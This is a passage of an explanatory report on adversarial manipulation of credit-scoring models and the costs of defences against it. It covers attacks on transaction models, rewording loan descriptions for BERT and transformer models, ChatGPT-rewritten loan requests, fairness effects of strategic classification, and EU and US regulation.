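After the competition, Zaytsev and colleagues rebuilt several of the leading solutions and tested them against one another. The table gives AUCs on the default data. In the first two attack columns, the attacks target the plain GRU and the single boosted model in the table. The last column uses the winning attacker's approach of practising on other boosted models.

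| Model | Clean | Attack on the GRU | Attack on the single boosted model | Attack on other boosted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRU | 0.704 | 0.396 | 0.692 | 0.688 |
| GRU averaged over ten shuffled samples | 0.713 | 0.705 | 0.711 | 0.713 |
| Single boosted model | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.378 | 0.604 |
| Five boosted models | 0.752 | 0.747 | 0.535 | 0.725 |
| Boosted models with a filter | 0.753 | 0.756 | 0.716 | 0.751 |

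Shuffling the transactions improved performance on clean data slightly, so their order evidently carried little information. Shuffling may also weaken attacks that add purchases at the end. Fursov and colleagues suspected that those attacks worked well because recurrent networks give more weight to the latest transactions. When a model averages over random orders, the added purchases no longer always come last.

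None of the three attacks in the table was designed for the shuffled GRU. A gradient attack that was designed for it lowered its AUC only to 0.698, but random shuffling interferes with gradients, so the small drop may reflect gradient masking. On a second dataset, about customers leaving a bank, five changes designed for the plain GRU lowered the shuffled version's AUC from 0.721 to 0.594, so its robustness on the default data didn't carry over.

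The winning defenders used the solutions in the last two rows. Three of the five boosted models, with three-quarters of the total weight, used only information that the attack could not change. The attack could affect only the remaining quarter, but it still reduced the AUC to 0.535. A boosted model that used no changeable information had an AUC of 0.688, which no attack under these rules could lower. Mixing protected and unprotected models therefore improved performance without an attack, but gave much less protection than would be expected from the weights.

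The filter, another boosted model, worked better. It checks transactions one at a time and removes any that look altered before the main models score the rest. With the filter, the AUC stayed above 0.71 under every attack tested, compared with 0.688 for ignoring all the data an attacker could change. But the filter had been trained on some of the competition's attacks, and none of the tests used an attack designed to get past it.

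### Keeping the model secret

Zaytsev and colleagues call concealing the model the strongest countermeasure. In their competition, attacks lowered AUC by about 0.4 when attackers had the model and by at most about 0.05 on average when they did not. However, the concealed models were also defended, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of secrecy alone.

The single boosted model gives a fairer comparison because it had no defence. Its AUC fell from 0.742 to 0.378 under an attack made for it, to 0.604 under one made for other boosted models, and to 0.719 under one made for the GRU. Secrecy therefore protected it well when the attacker guessed the wrong type of model, but much less when the guess was right. The gradient additions in the Skoltech tests followed the same order. They changed 86% of predictions when the attacker used the model itself, 56% with a substitute of the same design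 and 36% with a substitute of another design.

Attackers can often make a good guess at a model's design. Boosted trees are common in lending, and Nubank and Revolut have published the designs of their sequence models, though not the trained models. An attacker may not need the right design, since loan records forged to fool a quite different network also fooled TabPFN.

After a leak, a bank could train a replacement model within the two weeks that the competition suggests, since the largest training run for Nubank's model took seven days on eight processors. But if the replacement has the same design and differs only in the customers whose data it was trained on, the 56% column applies to an attacker who has the leaked model. Changing the type of model or its features would probably protect the bank better.

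The tournament did not let attackers submit a history, see the decision and try again. Real customers can do this slowly, as the fraudster with 30 SIM cards did. Secrecy therefore delays attackers, and the length of the delay depends on how many attempts the lender allows.

### Rewording a loan description

Applicants can change their text even more freely than their purchases. In *Credit Risk Meets Large Language Models* (2024), the language model BERT converts borrowers' descriptions of Lending Club loans into a risk score. Adding this score to the other features improved predictions of default. But a borrower can replace "I need money to clear my cards" with "I would like to pay off my cards" without spending anything. Both sentences are true, so checking documents, the best defence against an overstated income, doesn't help.

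Small changes to the wording of a loan description that leave its meaning intact can substantially alter the output of transformer-based credit models. Schwab and Kriebel (2026), in *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring*, showed this with peer-to-peer lending data and tested two defences. Adversarial training made the models more robust without reducing their predictive performance. Topic modelling, which represents a description by its themes instead of its exact wording, was more stable and easier to interpret.

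Topic modelling is a form of feature-space regularisation. If a model receives only a loan description's topic proportions, such as "80% debt consolidation, 20% home repairs", replacing "need" with "would like" in the description barely changes the model's input. A borrower can still lie about the purpose of the loan, but a lender can sometimes check that claim.

Schwab and Kriebel also found that robust models reduce mispricing and improve outcomes for all parties. For example, suppose a lender recovers nothing from defaulters and sets the interest on a one-year loan of $10,000 just high enough to cover expected defaults. A borrower with a 10% risk of default should then pay 11.1% interest.

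| Estimated risk | Interest rate | Effect if the true risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8.7% | The lender loses $217 on average |
| 10% | 11.1% | The lender breaks even |
| 12% | 13.6% | A borrower who repays pays $253 too much |

An unstable model can make either mistake even when the borrower hasn't manipulated anything. Someone who happens to use a phrase the model penalises pays more than an equally risky borrower who doesn't. A borrower who had found the wording that gets the lowest rate would pay more under a more robust model, but most honest borrowers have no way of knowing which wording that is.

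Transaction models are also vulnerable to rewording if customers can write some of the descriptions, such as the reference on a transfer to a friend. Ostroukhov and colleagues found that adding a pre-trained language model to read descriptions raised the AUC for credit scoring by a further 2.8%. At Nubank, general-purpose language models did slightly worse than the bank's own method of encoding transactions. Neither team tested what customers could gain by choosing the wording.

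### When everyone rewrites with ChatGPT

Borrowers can now use generative AI to improve their text without knowing anything about a lender's model. Cong, Guo and colleagues estimated the effect by rewriting old loan descriptions from Prosper (*Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age*, 2024 working paper, revised January 2026). They used 231,144 loan requests from April 2007 to October 2008, before generative AI writing tools existed. Lenders funded 19,484 of these requests, and 35.3% of the funded loans defaulted.

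The researchers asked ChatGPT to improve the writing and make the requests more likely to attract funding, without telling it which features of a text lenders favour. They then used a model trained to imitate Prosper's lenders to predict which rewritten requests would succeed. For some groups of borrowers, the rewriting raised approval rates by up to 6.52 percentage points. It also more than doubled the false positive rate (the rate at which lenders fund borrowers who default), raising it by 8.31 points.

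The descriptions rewritten by ChatGPT were more alike than the originals and had lost some of the information that people's writing carried about whether they would repay. The attacks above hide a signal for one applicant at a time, but when everybody uses the same tool, the signal becomes weaker for all applicants, including the honest borrowers it used to help.

Retraining the model on rewritten descriptions, labelled with the loans' true outcomes, is close to adversarial training, although nobody designed the rewriting to fool the model. In the simulation, lenders' return on investment fell from 23.9% to 14.5% when they kept lending as before. It rose to 20.6% when they adapted, partly by relying more on structured data such as credit history. Retraining recovered about two-thirds of the loss, but it could not restore information that the text no longer contained.

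These returns come from simulated decisions on loans made during a financial crisis, so today's lenders should not expect the same returns. Cong and colleagues calculate that, because the tool costs so little, the only stable outcome is that all borrowers use it. Prosper no longer uses borrowers' descriptions.

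## What the defences cost lenders and applicants

A lender bears the cost of a defence on every application but gains only from the manipulated ones. Whether the defence saves the lender money depends on how many applicants lie, how well their lies work and how many of those who lie would have repaid anyway. Honest applicants can also face a stricter approval threshold, extra requests for documents or a mistaken refusal.

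### A portfolio worked through

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a year for loans of $10,000. Of the applicants, 2,000 would default, costing the lender $6,000 each, and 8,000 would repay, earning it $1,500 each. At these amounts the lender breaks even on an applicant with a 20% risk of default, the same cut-off as in the earlier examples.

The error rates in the table are real results for the RLN network in TabularBench. The defended version combines adversarial training with synthetic loans from the TVAE generator.

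| | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers approved | 5,040 (63%) | 4,960 (62%) |
| Defaulters approved | 634 (31.7%) | 660 (33.0%) |
| Annual profit if nobody lies | $3.76 million | $3.48 million |
| Annual profit if every defaulter attacks | −$4.44 million | $3.16 million |

While nobody lies, the defence costs the lender $276,000 a year. If every defaulter attacked, the undefended lender would lose $8.20 million of its profit and the defended one $0.32 million. The defence pays for itself once the share of defaulters who attack exceeds

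(cost when nobody lies + fixed costs) / (losses prevented if every defaulter attacks)

With no fixed costs, this is 0.276 / (8.196 − 0.324), or 3.5% of defaulters, which is 70 people or 0.7% of all applicants. The benchmark's percentages for good borrowers are rounded to whole points, and one point is worth $120,000 here, so the true figure could be anywhere from 2% to 5% of defaulters.

The other assumptions matter more than the rounding.

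| Assumption | Break-even, share of defaulters | Break-even, share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| Validation and monitoring add $150,000 a year | 5.4% | 1.1% |
| The same, for a lender with 1,000 applications | 23% | 4.5% |
| Lies work a tenth as often, and the defence stops them all | 34% | 6.7% |
| Good borrowers lie as often and as successfully | 7.6% | 7.6% |

The last row differs so much from the first because the undefended model wrongly refuses 2,960 good borrowers. If they exaggerate too, they get their loans, and the lender earns $1,500 on each. A lender that approved everybody in this portfolio would break even instead of losing $4.44 million.

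Nobody has published the share of loan applicants who tailor their lies to a model. An estimated 0.84% of American mortgage applications (1 in 119) show signs of fraud, which is above the threshold in the first row and below all the others. Most of those cases probably involve cruder lies than the benchmark's attack, which had full knowledge of the model. On these numbers, adversarial training is easy to justify against a broker who has a copy of the model, but hard to justify when the lies are scattered and one-off.

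### Computing, review and validation

Adversarial training with k attack steps needs about k + 1 gradient passes for each update, k to build the manipulated records and one to train on them. FGSM, which takes one step, doubles the work, and PGD with 40 steps multiplies it by 41. If the lender manipulates only a fifth of the records in each batch, the 40-step version takes about nine times as long as ordinary training.

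Adversarial training may take minutes instead of seconds for a network with a few dozen inputs, but the extra computation is substantial for models that read whole transaction histories. The largest training run for Nubank's model took seven days on eight processors, so with ten attack steps per update it would take about 77 days on the same machines.

There are few measurements of how long these defences take in credit scoring. Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026) timed several methods on image classifiers in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*. Three ordinary kinds of adversarial training took 91 to 96 seconds. Versions that also protected the model's explanations took 589 to 607 seconds, because they had to recalculate an explanation during the attack.

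Staff time can easily cost more than computing. In the earlier example with 100,000 applications, a detector raised 5,850 alarms, of which 900 were correct. If each review takes half an hour at $40 an hour, the reviews cost $117,000, or $130 for each manipulation found. That is worth paying if a default costs $6,000. But suppose one in twenty of the 4,950 wrongly flagged applicants gives up when the lender asks for documents. If the lender would have approved them all and earned the portfolio's average profit of about $660 a loan, it loses another $164,000, which is more than it spends on the reviews.

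A lender also needs to check a changed model before relying on it. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), validation generally comes before a model's first use, and its timing and extent depend partly on how often and how much the model changes. A lender that regenerates its manipulated examples and retrains every quarter therefore pays for validation repeatedly.

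The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method based on statistical, economic or financial theory, which excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules. A check that the monthly instalment matches the loan amount is therefore not a model, but an isolation forest or an autoencoder probably is. A lender that adds a statistical detector then has a second model to validate, or a third if it switches between two scoring models. Under the guidance, banks should also consider how their models depend on one another.

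### A higher bar for people who would repay

A lender can offset manipulation by requiring a higher score from everyone. Suppose it wants to approve applicants whose true probability of repayment is at least 80%. Inflating the lender's estimate of that probability costs an applicant $50 in money and effort per percentage point, and the loan is worth $300 to each applicant. Applicants will pay for up to six points, so someone at 74% can just reach an 80% cutoff. The lender therefore raises the cutoff to 86%.

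| True probability of repayment | Bar at 80% | Bar at 86% |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | Pays $250, gets the loan | Would have to pay $550, gives up |
| 82% | Pays nothing, gets the loan | Pays $200, gets the loan |
| 90% | Pays nothing, gets the loan | Pays nothing, gets the loan |

The lender now approves exactly the people it wanted. But the applicant at 82%, who already deserved the loan, has to spend $200 to look better than they are, or the lender turns them down.

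In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call this cost the social burden. They define it as the lowest cost at which a person who would repay could get approved, averaged over all such people, whether or not each person incurs it. As the bar rises, the lender's accuracy after applicants have responded climbs to a peak and then falls, while the social burden never falls. Milli and colleagues prove that any change to the ordinary bar that makes the lender more accurate also increases the burden. They suggest setting the bar between the ordinary one and the most accurate one, or raising it gradually as applicants learn how the score works.

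The proof assumes that how hard a change is for an applicant depends only on how much safer it makes the applicant look. Under that assumption, every defence is equivalent to changing the approval cut-off. Real lenders can also verify applications, which adds far more difficulty to lying than to telling the truth, and they can put less weight on easily changed features, which reduces the gain from exaggerating. The theorem applies most directly when a lender only tightens its cut-off, as in the case of the TabularBench models that resisted attack by refusing more than half of all good borrowers.

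A lender can also account for the burden during training. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) adds a penalty that lets the designer trade accuracy against the effects on applicants.

Milli and colleagues illustrated their theory with 301,536 American credit scores, scaled from 0 to 100. Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so a higher cutoff excluded more of them. The researchers assumed a fixed cost for each extra point and calculated the burden on each group. The gap in burden widened as the cutoff rose, and widened faster when each point cost more. The data do not record who tried to improve their score.

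### When gaming costs some people more

Groups can bear different burdens even if their true risks are identical. Suppose inflating the score by one point costs a member of group A $50, as before, and a member of group B $100. Spending $300 then gains a member of A six points but a member of B only three. With the bar at 86%, the lender classifies A correctly but refuses members of B whose true probability is between 80% and 83%. With the bar at 83%, it classifies B correctly but approves members of A whose true probability is between 77% and 80%. Any bar in between leads to some errors of both kinds.

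Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, prove that this pattern holds generally in their model. If the lender must use one rule for everybody and chooses a sensible one, all its mistaken approvals go to the group that finds manipulation easier, and all its mistaken refusals go to the other. The lender cannot avoid this by learning exactly how hard manipulation is for each group, because a qualified member of one group and an unqualified member of the other can declare the same record.

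The analysis contains no credit data. The Kenyan phone experiment gives some idea of how much people can differ. Participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming twice as easy as those at the 10th. This ratio is the same as in the example, but it compares individuals rather than social groups.

Hu and colleagues construct a case in which subsidising the disadvantaged group's efforts to improve its score harms everyone except the lender. People have a single feature between 0 and 1. Members of the advantaged group qualify at 0.4 and members of the disadvantaged group at 0.3. Without a subsidy, the lender sets its bar at about 0.398 and classifies the disadvantaged group perfectly. When it can subsidise that group, it chooses to cover 44% of the group's costs and raises the bar to about 0.546. It then refuses qualified members of the disadvantaged group between 0.3 and 0.348,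 and those it still accepts pay more than before, even after the subsidy. Hu and colleagues note that a lender can prevent this by keeping its decisions the same when it introduces the subsidy.

### Differences between groups after adversarial training

These theories concern lenders that adjust a rule to account for how people respond to it. Adversarial training could affect groups in another way, by reducing the influence of features that identify good borrowers better in one group than in another.

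*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) provides the most careful recent measurements, though on census records rather than loans. The researchers trained a logistic regression and a small neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Sex was not an input to the models, but the researchers used it to compare results. They trained each model in the ordinary way, with ten-step PGD, and with PGD plus a limit on the gap between men's and women's predictions.

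The table gives results on clean data in percent or percentage points. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for high and low earners. A positive gap means the model predicts a high income more often for men.

| Model and training | Balanced accuracy | Gap among everyone | Gap among true high earners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 76.5 | 19.0 | 12.2 |
| Logistic regression, PGD | 74.0 | 18.5 | 17.3 |
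| Logistic regression, PGD and limit | 69.1 | 9.1 | −3.0 |
| Neural network, ordinary | 78.3 | 18.6 | 8.0 |
| Neural network, PGD | 77.5 | 18.3 | 8.7 |
| Neural network, PGD and limit | 74.3 | 10.0 | −8.7 |

Adversarial training hardly changed the overall gap, but for the logistic regression, the gap among true high earners grew by five points. In lending, this would correspond to a wider difference in approval rates between men and women who would all have repaid. A lender that monitored only overall approval rates would not notice it. The evidence is tentative because the experiment had only three runs, and this gap varied by four to five points between them.

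Adversarial training did help when the models were under attack. The strongest attack widened the overall gap to about 24 points for the ordinary models but only to about 19 for the adversarially trained ones. The wider gaps fit the warning by Chai, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy*, that a seemingly fair model can treat groups very differently after small changes to its inputs. The limit on the gap made both models less accurate, and although it halved the overall difference, it reversed the one among high earners, where the models now missed more men than women.

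Credit-scoring models can produce large gaps in approval rates between groups even without any defence. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) reports results from 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. A logistic regression approved a disadvantaged group at 67% of the rate for others. A neural network predicted defaults better, with an AUC of 0.792 instead of 0.734, but the ratio fell to 58%. Giving some training records more weight raised the ratio to 85% and lowered the AUC by 0.011. Alcarva also tested "adversarial debiasing", a method for reducing group differences that, despite its name, does not protect against falsified applications.

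### The "PGD paradox"

The fairness claim in OwnYourAI's *The PGD Paradox in Credit Scoring*, a company's summary of a research project, needs particular care. The summary reports that credit-scoring models were on average 15% more accurate under PGD than under FGSM, even though PGD is supposed to be the stronger attack. It also reports that privileged groups benefited more from the difference, by 7.6% on average and by 15.1% on the German Credit data.

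PGD may have done less damage than FGSM because it made smaller changes. In the summary's figures, it moved features by only about 0.18, while FGSM moved them by up to 0.30. PGD's steps may have been too small or too few, which is easy to overlook. For example, Rivas and Frank point out that the ten steps of 0.01 used in their training could move a feature by at most 0.10, although the nominal budget was 0.3. Their final tests used larger steps.

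PGD left the model more accurate than FGSM did, so it had not found the worst case. OwnYourAI interprets PGD's smaller changes as a sign of efficiency, but a fair comparison would give PGD enough steps to use the whole perturbation budget.

The group differences also provide little evidence about defences. They show that replacing one attack with a weaker one spares some groups more than others. The summary doesn't describe any adversarially trained model, so the "paradox" is not evidence that adversarial training makes lending less fair.

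### Reasons for a refusal

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to specific reasons for the refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough.

A defence can change those reasons even when it does not change the decision. Suppose an applicant's low declared income adds 0.30 to their log-odds of default and their credit-bureau record adds 0.20, so low income is the main reason for refusal. If the lender halves the weight on income to discourage lying, income's contribution falls to 0.15 and the bureau record becomes the main reason. Both explanations are accurate for their own model, but the second may be less useful to an honest applicant, because a person can sometimes raise their income within months, whereas missed payments stay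 on the record for years.

Explaining decisions to applicants is more complicated when an alarm switches the lender from one model to another. The lender has to take the reasons from the model that made the decision, so two similar applicants may receive different explanations because only one of them triggered the alarm. If the lender refuses somebody because of the alarm itself, reasons taken from the credit-scoring model would be misleading. Asking for documents first gives the lender a clearer reason for a refusal, such as being unable to verify the applicant's income.

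Adversarial training may make explanations harder to manipulate. Hahnemann and colleagues attacked image classifiers to change the model's answer, the highlighted area that explains it, or both. Ordinary adversarial training was very effective and outperformed defences designed specifically to protect explanations. But all the methods lowered accuracy on clean images, by 5 to 22 percentage points. An applicant has little reason to distort the explanation of their own refusal, so the benefit to a lender would come in reviews of approved loans, where a distorted explanation could lead an underwriter to overlook a false entry.

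### What tests in calm years miss

Researchers usually test a defence on loans from a single period. In *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, Baviskar (2025) tested whether attacks do more damage when the economy is under strain. Baviskar divided Lending Club loans from 2014 and 2015 into calm and stressed groups using the VIX, an index of expected volatility in American share prices. The index was below 15 for calm loans and above 20 for stressed ones. Baviskar trained a separate boosted-tree model for each group, then used PGD to attack 2,000 loans from each with a budget of 0.1.

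| | Calm | Stressed |
|---|---|---|
| AUC on clean data | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| AUC under attack | 0.9554 | 0.9123 |
| Defaulters missed at the median cut-off, clean | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Defaulters missed at the median cut-off, under attack | 2.3% | 5.8% |
| Rise in expected loss per loan | $334 | $320 |

The fall in AUC was almost twice as large for the stressed model, 0.088 against 0.045. SHAP explanations also changed more under attack.

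A perfect AUC on clean data makes these results hard to trust. Other researchers reach about 0.7 on Lending Club loans, so the features almost certainly leaked the outcome. Baviskar instead attributes the perfect score to highly separable features and treats it as a control.

The design has other weaknesses. The two models were trained on different numbers of loans, so the difference may come from the models rather than from the economy. The attack also relied on estimated slopes, which are usually zero in a tree ensemble. The expected loss did not rise more under stress. Share prices were volatile at times in 2014 and 2015, but the United States was not in recession. Baviskar did not test a defence.

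The portfolio above gives a partial answer to the question. Suppose a recession raises the share of applicants who would default from 20% to 30%, while the model's error rates stay the same. If no applicants lie, the undefended lender's profit falls from $3.76 million to $0.91 million. If 5% of defaulters attack successfully, the lender loses $0.41 million in a normal year, or 11% of its profit without lies, and $0.61 million in the recession, or 68%. The net gain from the defence rises from about $118,000 to $251,000.

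This calculation leaves out two effects that could be larger. In a downturn, people who have lost their jobs have more reason to misstate their income, and the links between features and default may change, which could weaken the defence as well as the model. A useful experiment would train defended and undefended models on loans from calm years, then attack both on loans from a later downturn. This would match a lender's situation, since lenders must train their models before they have data from the next recession.

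### What law and supervisors require

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, as the trade association Leaseurope notes. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures against inputs designed to make a model err, which covers evasion attacks. The article sets no threshold for attack success rate or perturbation budget and doesn't prescribe adversarial training or any other method. It requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, so if a defence lowers accuracy on clean data, the drop will show up there.

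These duties do not yet apply to credit scoring. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules for the list of high-risk systems that includes credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the original date as 2 August 2026. It also notes that the amendments extend the legal basis for processing certain personal data to detect bias, which could help lenders check whether a defence affects groups differently.

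The Act's high-risk list excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A separate detector that sends suspicious applications to an investigator may therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, even though they apply to the credit-scoring model. A detector that selects which model will score an applicant is harder to separate from the scoring system.

American supervisors ask for less. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. The new guidance is not binding and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, though they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance covers conventional machine learning but excludes generative AI. It recommends monitoring whether models still work as products, customers, data and markets change,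 but does not include deliberate manipulation in that list.

The version of *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also withdrew 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models. The regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use AI. For now, an American bank that wants to test its credit-scoring model against an adaptive attacker has to set its own standard.
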